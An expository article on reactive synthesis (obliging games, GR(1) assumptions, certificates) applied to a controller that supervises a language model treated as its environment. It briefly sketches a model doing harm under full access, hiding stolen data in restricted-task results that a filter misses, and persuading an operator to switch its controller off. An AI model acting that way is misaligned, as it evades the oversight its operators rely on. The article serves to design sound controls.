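# Weakened environment models in reactive synthesis: rational, cooperative and assume-admissible approaches when the environment is a language model

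## The synthesis problem and the hostile opponent

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a program that must keep meeting a stated requirement while it interacts indefinitely with surroundings it does not control. The program is the controller, and everything outside it that can affect the outcome is the environment. Textbook examples include engine control units, autopilots and medical devices. If the environment is a language model, the controller is the program that decides which tools the model can call, which files it can change and when it has to stop.

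The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, and J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published a foundational solution in 1969. A synthesis algorithm has to produce a controller from the requirement alone, whereas in model checking, a better-known relative, an engineer writes the controller and an algorithm searches it for violations of the requirement.

At each step the environment sets some inputs and the controller answers with outputs. The requirement, or specification, is a condition on the whole infinite sequence of inputs and outputs. Designers usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step. F p means that p holds now or at some later step. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, because at every step p holds either then or later.

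*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reproduces a typical small specification, for a detector with one input for each of 27 clients and a single output. The detector may turn its output on only if every client has reported since the output was last on, and it must eventually do so if every client reports. A correct circuit records which clients have reported in a 27-bit register, turns the output on when the register is full, and then clears the register. The first requirement is a safety requirement, so a finite log can show that it was violated. The second is a liveness requirement, which no finite log can refute because the output may still turn on later.

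A specification is realizable if some controller meets it whatever the environment does. A specification can be unrealizable without being contradictory. For example, many sequences of inputs and outputs satisfy "the output is on exactly when the next input will be on", but no controller can guarantee it, because the environment sees the output and can then choose the opposite input.

### From a formula to a game

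Theorists find controllers by treating synthesis as a game between two players on a finite directed graph. Bruyère gives the standard definitions in *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs*. Each vertex represents a configuration of the system and belongs to one player, who picks an outgoing edge whenever the play reaches it. Every vertex has at least one successor, so a play never ends. A history is a finite opening stretch of a play, and a strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every history. A strategy can depend on the whole history, but memoryless strategies need only the current vertex, and others need a bounded amount of memory, like the detector's register. A winning strategy meets its player's objective against every strategy of the other player. Synthesis looks for a controller, which is a winning strategy in the form of a finite machine.

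In the classical setting the game is zero-sum, so the environment's objective is the exact complement of the controller's. The environment is called hostile because the controller must succeed against *every* strategy available to the environment. The term does not imply that the environment has a motive.

An LTL formula describes whole plays, but an algorithm on a graph needs a condition it can check locally. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads the play and assigns each step a whole number called a priority. The product of the graph and the automaton is a parity game, which the controller wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. *Lasso Games* (2026) notes that parity games are positionally determined,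 meaning that from every vertex one of the two players has a memoryless winning strategy.

Determinacy means that if no controller wins, a single environment strategy defeats every controller. Without determinacy, the lack of a winning controller would imply only that each controller fails against some environment strategy, perhaps a different one each time. The single strategy is a witness that the specification is unrealizable, and a designer can use it to see which powers of the environment cause the problem. The theorem depends on the rules of these games, where players move in turn and see every move.

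### What synthesis costs, and how well language models do it

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The time hierarchy theorem separates double from single exponential time, so this result, unlike many hardness results, does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. The new results of late 2026 do not change it.

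The known time bound for the last step, solving the game once it is built, has improved. For decades the best algorithms for parity games took more than polynomial time. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, solve a related kind of game, in which each edge carries a numerical reward and the players contest the long-run average. If the graph has no random vertices, the number of arithmetic operations their algorithm needs is polynomial in the size of the graph and independent of the size of the rewards. A parity game on n vertices becomes a mean-payoff game if every edge that leaves a vertex of priority p gets the reward (−n)^p. On any simple cycle the largest priority then outweighs all the others together, so the sign of the average determines who wins. These rewards can be extremely large, and the running time of earlier algorithms grew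 with them, but the new algorithm solves the resulting game, and therefore the parity game, in polynomial time. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games of perfect information with chance moves.

This helps LTL synthesis little in the worst case, because translating a formula can produce an automaton doubly exponential in the formula's length, and a polynomial in that size is still doubly exponential. It mainly helps designers who draw a modest graph by hand and attach a simple objective to it.

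In practice, synthesis tools do far better than the worst case suggests. Their annual competition, SYNTCOMP, had 1586 LTL benchmarks in 2025. The winner, ltlsynt, which uses automata and game-solving, solved 1297 of them. SemML, which adds machine-learned heuristics to such methods, solved 1295.

Reasoning models have now passed both. In the experiments of *Natural Synthesis*, a model received each specification as text and had to write either a circuit that satisfies it or, if it was unrealizable, an environment strategy that proves this (determinacy guarantees that one exists). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1392 benchmarks at the first attempt, 640 of them realizable and 752 unrealizable. After two rounds of repairing its answers using counterexamples from a model checker, it had solved 1467. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 1193 to 1355 in the same way. The margin of 170 over ltlsynt is more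 significant than its size suggests, because most of the benchmarks are routine. *SemML 2.0* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred are "interesting" and considers a few dozen extra solutions significant.

Two months earlier, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) had found the opposite. It tested the older GPT-5 on 433 realizable benchmarks, with one try at each, medium reasoning and no feedback. GPT-5 solved 229, while ltlsynt solved 396. The results table in *Natural Synthesis* reports the 229 out of all 1586 benchmarks, which greatly understates GPT-5's success rate. The newer model accounts for only part of the difference between the two studies. The later experiments also allowed the highest reasoning setting and an easier output language, and GPT-5.5 solved just 123 with reasoning switched off.

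None of these systems is correct by construction, so both groups ran every answer through a model checker. In the earlier study, GPT-5 produced 361 candidates in its better output format. Of these, 229 passed, 51 had syntax errors, and 41 exceeded the time limit. The remaining 40 were well-formed programs that violated the specification, and a reader could easily have mistaken one for a solution. Egolf and colleagues also had to set the checker to reject machines that deadlock, because a machine that stops has no infinite run that could violate the specification. Checking a finished controller is much easier than finding one, and a successful check is valid no matter who wrote the controller, which matters if a language model writes a controller that will supervise a language model.

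### A language model as the environment

To use a language model as the environment, a designer has to turn free text into moves. The model emits a string, a tool call or a block of code, and a filter (such as a permission check, a test suite or a second model) sorts it into one of finitely many classes, each of which is an edge of the graph.

Once the graph's edges are fixed, a designer who treats the language model as a hostile opponent doesn't need a theory of its goals. The model picks its words partly at random, and its choices may depend on its whole context or on training that nobody fully understands. A winning strategy for the controller works regardless, because it handles every path that the model's choices can produce in the graph.

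The designer does need the graph to be right. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente et al., 2015) requires a strategy to always choose a successor along an existing edge, so "every strategy of the environment" means every strategy that uses the listed moves. If the model writes a comment that persuades an operator to switch the controller off, and the graph has no such edge, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover what happened. The same holds if the filter classifies a harmful program as "work", because the play in the graph then differs from events in the world. No guarantee covers moves missing from the graph, under the hostile rule or any gentler one.

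### The delegation game

The following game is roughly the smallest in which these choices matter. A controller repeatedly gives a model tasks and decides each time how much access to grant. For example, the model could be a coding agent that works either in a sealed sandbox or with credentials for the live system.

| State | Who chooses | Next states | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | controller | m1, m2 | grant restricted access (m1) or full access (m2) |
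| m1 | model | d1, c | work (d1) or idle (c) |
| m2 | model | d2, c, b | work (d2), idle (c) or harm (b) |
| d1 | no choice | c | a task done under restricted access |
| d2 | no choice | c | a task done under full access |
| b | no choice | b | harm, for ever |

Play starts at c. The full goal, φ = G not-b and GF d2, is that harm never happens and the model completes full-access tasks infinitely often. Work under restricted access is harmless but does not count towards φ.

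The environment can be one of three models. The *worker* has the objective GF d2. The *indifferent model* has the objective "always true", which every play satisfies, so all its strategies are equally good for it. The *harm-seeker* has the objective F b. No path leads out of b, so a play that visits d2 infinitely often never visits b. On this graph, the worker's objective is therefore equivalent to φ. Writing φ in two parts is still useful because the controller can guarantee one of them without the other.

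The hostile model differs from all three because its objective is the failure of φ. It can achieve this either by reaching b or by completing only finitely many full-access tasks. Idling forever therefore achieves a hostile model's objective but not a harm-seeker's.

φ is unrealizable against a hostile model, because the model can defeat every controller by always choosing b at m2. If the controller ever grants full access, the play reaches b and G not-b fails. If it never does, the play never visits d2 and GF d2 fails. Determinacy guarantees that a single winning strategy like this one exists whenever the specification is unrealizable.

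Even without the harmful edge, the controller could not guarantee φ, because a hostile model could idle at m2 every time and GF d2 would fail. The model may do damage or do nothing, and an assumption that rules out one can still allow the other.

For G not-b alone, the standard method works backwards from the bad state, b, to find every position from which the model can force harm. These are b itself and m2, where the model chooses the next move and one of its edges leads to b. The model cannot force harm from m1, whose successors are d1 and c, or from c, where the controller can choose m1, so the computation stops. The controller can therefore enforce G not-b only by always granting restricted access, since a single grant of full access lets the model move to b.

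This is the complete hostile solution, and it achieves little. The controller treats a worker the same way as a harm-seeker, and d2 never occurs. Even d1 depends on the model's choice. A goal requiring only endless restricted-access work would also be unrealizable, because a hostile model can idle at m1.

The safety half also depends on a fact about the world, that m1 has no edge to b. A cautious designer who doubts the sandbox might add that edge. Then m1 becomes a losing position, and so does c, because both its successors are now losing, and the controller can enforce nothing. So a designer cannot make up for uncertainty about the sandbox by adding every conceivable bad move. Someone has to establish, by means other than game theory, that restricted access really is restricted.

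### Why designers weaken the opponent

Brenguier and colleagues call a fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction", because an environment usually has its own goal, and that goal is rarely to falsify the controller's specification. They grant that the abstraction is simple, and that it is sound because a strategy that wins against a hostile environment wins against any other. But synthesis may report that no controller exists when one would exist if the environment's real objective were taken into account, or it may return a controller that is needlessly cautious. Both problems occur in the delegation game if the model is in fact a worker. Synthesis reports φ as unrealizable, and the controller it returns for G not-b rejects the help that would have achieved φ.

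Weakening the opponent usually means requiring the controller to win against a smaller set of environment strategies instead of all of them. Designers can define this set by writing down assumptions about the environment's behaviour. They can also give the environment an objective and suppose that play settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Or they can suppose only that the environment plays admissible strategies, those for which no alternative does at least as well against every controller strategy and better against some. In obliging games, a more careful variant, the controller must enforce safety against all environment strategies but only has to keep the rest of the goal possible in case the environment cooperates.

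Any controller that achieves φ must grant full access infinitely often, and the model can do harm at every grant. An assumption about the model therefore has to exclude b at every grant, and it also has to exclude the model idling forever from some point on. The first requirement is much stricter, because a model can idle a million times and then return to work without violating φ, while a single harm violates it permanently. Past conduct is limited evidence that the assumption holds, since a thousand completed tasks at d2 are consistent with all three models, including the harm-seeker, whose objective, F b, has no deadline.

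The controller can also exploit a badly written assumption. If the requirement is that the controller succeeds provided the environment meets its own objective, the controller can satisfy it by making the environment fail. Brenguier and colleagues give an example in which the controller satisfies such a requirement by steering play to a state where neither side can meet its objective.

The larger risk is that, if the assumption is false, the designer can lose the half of the goal that was already secure. The hostile solution to the delegation game guarantees G not-b against a worker, an indifferent model, a harm-seeker and anything else that keeps to the listed moves. A controller that aims for φ has to give up that guarantee at the first visit to m2, and from then on safety depends on the assumption about how the model will behave.

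## Guaranteeing safety while leaving room for cooperation

An obliging game, introduced by Chatterjee, Horn and Löding in 2010, lets a designer seek useful work from the model while keeping a guarantee against a hostile environment. The designer splits the goal in two. The controller must enforce the *strong objective* against every strategy of the environment, as under the hostile rule, but only has to keep the *weak objective* possible in case the environment cooperates. This is the first method to try because enforcing the strong objective requires no assumption about the model's goals. If it yields enough work, the designer can skip the riskier methods.

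### Gracious strategies

Formally, an obliging game is a game graph with a strong objective S and a weak objective W. Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, use the standard definition, under which a controller's strategy is gracious if it meets two conditions:

- Every play consistent with the strategy satisfies S.
- Every finite history consistent with the strategy has an infinite continuation that is also consistent with it and satisfies W.

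By the first condition, the continuation in the second also satisfies S. Since the strategy fixes the controller's moves, only the environment determines whether that continuation happens. The second condition covers every history, however many times the environment has failed to cooperate, so a gracious controller must always leave it a way to cooperate.

In the delegation game, let S be G not-b and W be GF d1. The strategy of always granting restricted access is gracious because no play reaches b and, after any history, the model can keep completing restricted-access tasks forever. It is the only gracious strategy because no other strategy enforces S.

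Solving the hostile game already gave this controller, so on this graph the designer learns only that work stays possible. The designer gains more when the controller has several ways to be safe. For example, the graph could have another state, off, which the controller can choose at c and which no play leaves. Switching the model off at the first step would also enforce G not-b, so a solver for the hostile game might return a controller that does this as readily as the useful one. Adding the weak objective GF d1 excludes the controller that switches the model off.

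Now let W be GF d2. No gracious strategy exists, because the controller would have to grant full access at some point to keep d2 reachable, and S rules that out.

The same reasoning gives a simple procedure for any safety objective S and any W that asks for some state to recur:

1. Keep only the states from which the controller can enforce S, and the controller moves that stay among them.
2. Delete every state from which no remaining path satisfies W, and every state from which the environment can force the play into a deleted one.
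3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. A gracious strategy exists if the starting state survives.

With GF d2, the first step removes m2, which leaves no path from c to d2. An obliging game can offer the model only opportunities whose misuse would not violate the strong objective, so it cannot offer full access.

A reviewer cannot tell from a log, even an infinite one, whether a controller is gracious, and so has to examine the controller itself. Suppose the model idles forever under restricted access. One controller would have kept granting access if the model had worked, while another would have switched the model off after its first completed task. Both produce the same log, but only the first is gracious. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, make the general point that a requirement of this kind is not a property of individual plays, so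 no rewritten LTL specification can replace it.

### Controllers that win by blocking requests

Obliging games also repair a common fault in specifications that promise something on condition that the environment does its part. Many of these belong to a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its central form is

(GF a1 and … and GF aj) → (GF g1 and … and GF gk),

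where each a is an assumption about the environment and each g is a guarantee that the controller owes. Designers can add safety conditions on both sides. If the assumptions are requests and the guarantees are grants, the formula means that if every request recurs for ever, every grant must too. The fragment is popular because synthesis for it takes time quadratic in the size of the game graph.

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so an ordinary winning controller can satisfy the formula by preventing one request from recurring. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can park against a door to keep it shut forever, and then it no longer has to keep visiting the rooms.

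Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. Majumdar and colleagues used slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, on a maze of six cells that a robot shares with a moving obstacle. Each has two corners to visit infinitely often, and both need the narrow middle passage to get between them. The designer assumes that the obstacle will keep visiting its corners. The controller from slugs waits for the obstacle to go up, then moves the robot into the obstacle's lower corner and keeps it there forever. The obstacle can then no longer satisfy the assumption, so the robot doesn't have to reach its own goals.

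The remedy is to take the whole implication as S and the assumptions as W. The controller must then always leave open at least one play on which every request and every grant recurs. Majumdar and colleagues call such a strategy non-conflicting, and they describe obliging games as related but more demanding. That description is correct if S is the guarantee alone, because the controller must then satisfy the guarantee even when the environment violates its assumptions. If S is the implication, the two requirements coincide, as Krishna and colleagues note.

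The standard GR(1) algorithm builds the set of winning states by repeated passes over the graph. It adds a state if, from there, the controller can force progress towards a guarantee or keep the play away from an assumption for ever. It can give both kinds of state the same rank, so the finished strategy, which follows the ranks, does not favour progress towards the guarantee over blocking the assumption. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth, innermost loop to the algorithm's three. A state from which the controller can avoid an assumption now counts as winning only if some path also leads from it towards the guarantee. The known bound for ℓ nested loops of this type is the number of states to the power ℓ/2, rounded up, so the bound is quadratic for both three and four loops.

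In practice, the non-conflicting controllers are much larger. On five mazes of different sizes, the standard algorithm returned a blocking controller every time. For the maze with 20 goals per player, that controller had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting one had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. Most of the extra states are needed to pursue the robot's goals at all, which the blocking controller avoids by parking the robot. In a variant where the obstacle could jump over the robot, making blocking impossible, the standard controller for the same maze grew to 3,926 states and the non-conflicting one had 6,000.

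A limitation that matters for a language model is that the method assumes the environment can take any path in the graph. In the maze, if the obstacle has to return to its lower corner to recharge before going to the upper one, the non-conflicting robot still blocks it. Likewise, the graph may have an edge from m1 to d1 even though the model cannot finish any task without a credential that the sandbox withholds. The controller then counts as non-conflicting, but no work gets done. A designer can test for this beforehand by running the model with restricted access and checking whether it ever reaches d1.

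The other limitation is that a gracious controller may still drop every guarantee as soon as one assumption fails. Krishna and colleagues show that the direct way to also make it satisfy as many guarantees as possible takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

### Witness games

GR(1) covers only some objectives. The general problem is difficult because S must hold on every play, while W must only remain achievable from every history. According to Hausmann and Piterman, the inventors of obliging games noted that the environment may have no single ordinary strategy that counters every controller. An ordinary environment strategy produces one play against each controller, and a play on which W fails does not show that the controller fails, because a gracious strategy allows such plays.

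Hausmann and Piterman's solution is a new game on the same graph, in which the controller has to announce the future that it is keeping open:

1. At a state v, the controller proposes a *witness*, a complete infinite play that starts at v.
2. The environment follows the witness one state at a time.
3. Wherever the environment owns the current state, it can leave the witness for any successor of that state. The controller must then propose a new witness from there.
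4. If the environment eventually stays on one witness for ever, the controller wins if the whole play satisfies both S and W. If the environment leaves witnesses infinitely often, the controller wins if the play that they have actually traced satisfies S.

The controller wins the witness game exactly when it has a gracious strategy in the original game. If it has a gracious strategy, it can always propose a continuation that satisfies W, because the definition guarantees that such a continuation exists. Conversely, if it can win the witness game, it obtains a gracious strategy by following its latest witness until the environment departs from it, then switching to a new witness. At every history, the environment can bring about W by staying on the current witness. Every play satisfies S, whether the environment eventually stays on one witness or keeps leaving.

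When W is GF d1, the controller in the delegation game proposes repeating the cycle c, m1, d1 forever. If the model idles at m1, it leaves this witness, and the controller proposes the same cycle again. The controller wins even if this happens infinitely often, because the play never reaches b.

The witness game is an ordinary two-player game with uncountably many positions. Donald Martin's theorem guarantees that one player has a winning strategy in such a game whenever the objective is a Borel set, a very broad class that includes everything LTL can express. Obliging games are therefore determined in this sense, so a failed synthesis again comes with a single environment strategy that a designer can inspect. The earlier observation still holds for ordinary strategies, because determinacy here depends on letting the environment see the announced future as well as the past.

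The delegation game with W set to GF d2 shows why the environment needs that information. The environment wins by following every witness until it reaches m2 and then leaving it for b. If the witness goes through m2, S fails. If it never does, the environment follows it forever, d2 never occurs, and W fails. But to stay on the witness, the environment needs information at each visit to m1 about whether the witness continues with work or with idling. If it chose the wrong move infinitely often, the controller would no longer have to satisfy W.

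### Certificates, and what they save

No algorithm can search uncountably many witnesses. Hausmann and Piterman make the game finite for Emerson-Lei objectives, which are Boolean combinations of conditions such as "this colour recurs for ever" and "this colour eventually stops", where colours are labels on the edges of the graph. Every LTL objective takes this form once it is translated into an automaton. For these objectives, a witness can always be chosen to be a lasso, which is a finite stem followed by a finite loop that repeats for ever. A lasso that satisfies both S and W is a valid *certificate*. On a graph with n states, with s colours in S and w in W, a stem of length n·s and a loop of length (s + w + 1)(n + 1) are enough.

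In the resulting certificate game, the controller picks a valid certificate, and the environment either accepts it and loses or chooses a position at which to leave. The game records the colours of S that the play passes before leaving. If the environment leaves infinitely often, the recorded colours determine the winner.

The controller needs less memory as a result. The older method translates W into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts a play if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often, and the controller must store that machine's state. For some objectives the machine is exponentially larger than W. A controller based on certificates stores only which certificate it is following, its position in that certificate, and whatever S alone requires. Since no state occurs more than 2s + w times in a certificate, the total is at most n(2s + w) times the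 memory that S requires, so it depends linearly on W.

The table compares the bounds on memory. A Streett objective requires that, for every pair of request and grant, if the request occurs infinitely often, so does the grant. A Rabin objective, the opposite kind of condition, requires that, for at least one pair, one event occurs infinitely often and the other eventually stops. In the table, s and w count priorities for parity objectives, pairs for Rabin and Streett objectives, and colours for Emerson-Lei objectives.

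| Strong objective | Weak objective | Older bound on memory | Bound with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity, s | Rabin, w | s(4w + 2) | (2s + 2w)n |
| parity, s | Streett, w | 2^(w+1)·s·w | (2s + 2w)n |
| Rabin, s | Streett, w | 2^(w+1)·s·w | (4s + 2w)n |
| Streett, s | Streett, w | (s + 1)!·2^(w+2)·w | (4s + 2w)·s!·n |
| Emerson-Lei, s | Emerson-Lei, w | (s + 1)!·2^(w+2)·w | (2s + w)·s!·n |

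The new bounds are sometimes larger than the older ones, because they contain the factor n and most of the older ones don't. For a graph of 100 states, a strong Rabin objective with one pair and a weak objective with 20 Streett pairs, the new bound is 4,400 memory values and the older one is about 42 million. With only five Streett pairs, the new bound is 1,400 and the older one is 320. The older bound is also usually lower when the weak objective is a Rabin condition. The factor n arises because the controller remembers where its current certificate began. Hausmann and Piterman conjecture that controllers could avoid this factor by sharing certificates between starting points, but they left this open in 2024.

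Running times improve similarly. The certificate game is exponentially large because it contains every possible certificate. Instead of listing them, the algorithm checks whether a suitable one exists by testing whether an automaton accepts anything. For Rabin and Streett conditions, this test takes polynomial time. With a Rabin objective as S and a Streett objective as W, the older time bound contains the factor (w·2^w)^6, whereas the new one is polynomial in w. If W is an arbitrary Emerson-Lei objective, the test is NP-complete and the time bound remains exponential, but the memory bound is still linear in w.

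For GR(1), the general method improves the older time bound only by a factor equal to the number of assumptions. The dedicated algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues has a smaller time bound than both, so it is the better choice for a GR(1) specification. These differences don't matter for a graph as small as the delegation game, where the certificate bound allows 18 memory values and the gracious controller needs one.

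### What a bad model can still do

The strong objective holds whatever the model's goals are, but the model can still do no work. If it idles at m1 forever, the system is provably safe but completes no tasks, and the controller has still met both of its obligations because the model could have worked at any time.

Asking the controller to give the model as many chances as possible to help doesn't fully solve this. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) uses obliging games to compute strategies that maximize an opponent's opportunities to make moves that help the controller. In one of its examples, the controller can either offer the opponent another opportunity or stop and take a modest guaranteed result. Offering one more opportunity is always better than stopping, but a controller that never stops loses the guaranteed result, so no best strategy exists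 and someone has to decide when the controller should stop.

A harmful move that the designer left out of S is a more serious problem. Suppose the model can hide stolen data in the result of a restricted-access task. We represent this with a new state x, reachable from m1 and leading back to c, and keep the off state from before. If S is still only G not-b, a controller without a weak objective can switch the model off after the first leak, and an engineer might well add that rule by hand. A gracious controller for GF d1 cannot, because d1 is unreachable from off. It must keep granting restricted access however many leaks its monitor records, even though the designer added the weak objective so that a good model could be useful.

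If the graph has a waiting state that leads back to c, a gracious controller can still keep the play in that state for any finite time after each leak. This slows the leaks but cannot limit their total number, because the controller must eventually offer access again and the model can leak every time.

Adding G not-x to S closes the channel, but the model can then violate S from m1. The only safe controller therefore switches the model off, and GF d1 cannot be achieved. A less drastic repair changes both objectives. Let S require that b never happens and x happens at most once, and let W be "GF d1 or F x". After a leak, W is already true, so the controller no longer has to keep work possible. The controller that grants restricted access until the first leak and then switches the model off is gracious for these objectives.

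The repair fails if the filter classifies a leaking result as ordinary work, because the controller then never detects the leak and must keep granting access.

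## Writing assumptions that the controller cannot void

A controller that enforces G not-b against a hostile model can never grant full access, so a designer who wants φ has to assume something about the model. The standard method is to write the assumption as a formula A and the controller's duties as a formula Gua, then synthesize a controller that satisfies A → Gua on every play. Because A is explicit, a reviewer can test and dispute it. But the controller may be able to satisfy the implication by making A false, as the robot does when it parks against a door.

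### Winning by breaking the assumption

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win, provided that none of his players gets injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win, or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

In the formal example, the environment sends requests and the controller should grant each one at the next step. The designer assumes that requests recur forever and that the environment never repeats a request before it gets a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because it forces the environment to break one of these assumptions. After the first request, the environment either sends another without having received a grant or stays silent forever, so that requests no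 longer recur.

The same thing happens in the delegation game under an assumption that looks sensible. Suppose a designer thinks a model that keeps completing restricted-access tasks should get full access, and so sets A = GF d1 and Gua = φ. The controller that always grants full access satisfies A → φ because the play never visits m1, so d1 never occurs and A is false on every play. The implication holds whether the model works, idles forever, or moves to b at the first opportunity. A model checker would correctly report that this controller meets its specification.

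Some GR(1) tools interpret the implication more strictly and require the controller to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the controller that never grants, because its first missed grant comes before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But if the guarantee only requires each request to get a grant eventually, no single step violates it, and the controller can again win by granting nothing.

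In the delegation game, the strict reading excludes the controller that always grants full access. GF d1 has no safety part that the model could violate first, so the controller must enforce G not-b throughout. It can then grant only restricted access, so d2 never occurs and the specification is unrealizable. This is the right result, but the strict reading gives it only because harm is a safety violation.

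### Four aims for a controller

Bloem and colleagues accept that A → Gua captures correctness, but they want more from a good controller. They propose four aims:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when an assumption fails. If a flight control system assumes fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, the plain implication lets it stop serving every plane when too many arrive.
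- **Never give up.** If no strategy guarantees success, still play so that success remains possible against an environment that is not doing its worst.
- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

They express the differences as scores for the four possible outcomes. Only the order within a column matters.

| Outcome | Be correct | Don't be lazy | Cooperate |
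|---|---|---|---|
| A holds, Gua holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A fails, Gua holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A holds, Gua fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A fails, Gua fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Never give up" has no column because it concerns how the controller plays when it cannot guarantee a good outcome. Most of the trouble with the implication comes from the last row, where both the assumption and the guarantee fail. Such plays fully satisfy the ordinary specification but get the worst cooperative scores. In the delegation game with A = GF d1, every play that ends in b belongs in that row.

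Laziness is a particular problem for a controller that supervises a language model, because the guarantees matter most once the model starts to break assumptions. To address this, Krishna and colleagues compute a strategy in advance for each subset of the assumptions that the environment might fulfil, then use a run-time monitor to choose among the strategies. None of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared in 2014 achieved all four aims.

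### Assumptions the environment can keep by itself

One remedy is to restrict what counts as an assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) requires A to be realizable for the environment, meaning that some environment strategy makes A true whatever the controller does. The test is ordinary synthesis with the roles swapped. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same requirement and shows that the test is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, as hard as synthesis itself.

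GF d1 fails the test because the controller can withhold restricted access. The obvious repair is to assume GF m1 → GF d1, meaning that if the model gets restricted access infinitely often, it completes restricted tasks infinitely often. The model can enforce this by always working at m1.

With the repaired assumption, φ is unrealizable again. If the controller ever grants full access, the model can choose b. The play then never returns to m1, so the assumption holds and φ fails. If the controller never grants full access, the model can work at m1 forever, so the assumption holds but d2 never occurs. Good work under restricted access therefore never supported the conclusion that full access is safe. The original specification was realizable only because the controller could void its assumption.

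A designer who wants a controller to achieve Gua under A could require A → Gua on every play, or require Gua only against environment strategies that enforce A. Aminof and colleagues prove that, if A is enforceable, a controller meeting one requirement exists exactly when a controller meeting the other does. Any controller that meets the first also meets the second, since A holds on every play against a strategy that enforces it. For the converse, suppose no controller satisfies A → Gua on every play. By determinacy, a single environment strategy then makes A true and Gua false against every controller. This strategy enforces A, so no controller meets the second requirement either.

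An individual controller can still satisfy the second requirement without the first. It may fail against an environment that fulfils A when playing against this controller but would violate A against another. Aminof and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to guard against such environments, because the environment does not know which strategy the controller chose. That argument is weaker for a language model that may have read the controller's source code. If some controller meets the second requirement, some controller also meets the full implication, so the full implication is the better choice here.

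Testing enforceability only from the start can miss assumptions that the controller can void later. For example, the assumption "G not-d2 or GF d1" requires the model either to never complete a full-access task or to complete restricted tasks infinitely often. The model can enforce this from the start by never working at m2. But once it has completed a full-access task, only GF d1 can make the assumption true, and the controller can prevent that by withholding restricted access.

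In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2016) calls an assumption *ensurable* if, after every history where it can still come true, the environment has a strategy that makes it true. He proves that these are exactly the assumptions no controller can void. Such a strategy works against every controller, and if the environment lacks one after one of these histories, determinacy gives the controller a strategy that makes the assumption false from there.

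Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a GR(1) specification non-well-separated if the controller can win by voiding the assumptions instead of fulfilling the guarantees. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on auditing synthesized robot controllers, describes a check that uses the assumptions alone to determine whether the controller can force a violation. The check also determines whether the controller can force it whatever the environment's initial choice, as with GF d1, or only from some later state, as with "G not-d2 or GF d1".

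Designers can also compute an assumption instead of guessing one. Chatterjee and colleagues start from an unrealizable specification and weaken it in two steps. The first removes a minimal set of environment edges from the game graph. The second makes some of the remaining edges *fair*, so that if the environment can take a fair edge infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often. In the delegation game, the first step removes the edge from m2 to b and the second makes the edge from m2 to d2 fair. The result is

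A′ = G not-b and (GF m2 → GF d2).

Under this assumption, the model never does harm, and if it gets full access infinitely often, it completes full-access tasks infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of fair edges is NP-hard in general, but finding a set from which no edge can be dropped takes polynomial time for goals such as GF d2.

A′ is a much better assumption than GF d1. The model can enforce it from any history without harm by always working at m2, so no controller can void it. It is also permissive in the sense of *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023), meaning that every play that achieves φ also satisfies the assumption. GF d1 is not permissive, because a play that repeats d2 forever achieves φ without any restricted task.

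A′ is nevertheless a very strong assumption. If the controller always grants full access, A′ and φ are true on exactly the same plays, so the designer is assuming what the controller was supposed to guarantee. Brenguier points out that the goal itself is always a sufficient assumption, but a useless one because it leaves nothing to synthesize. A′ avoids this only formally, because the controller must still decide whether to grant full access.

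The requirement of enforceability can also be too strict. In the maze that a robot shares with a moving obstacle, the obstacle cannot enforce the assumption that it keeps visiting the maze's corners, because the robot can block its way. Without the assumption, though, the designer could not describe an obstacle that would visit the corners if the robot let it. The designer can instead keep the assumption and forbid the controller to exploit it, as with non-conflicting controllers. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any assumption.

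### The cooperation hierarchy

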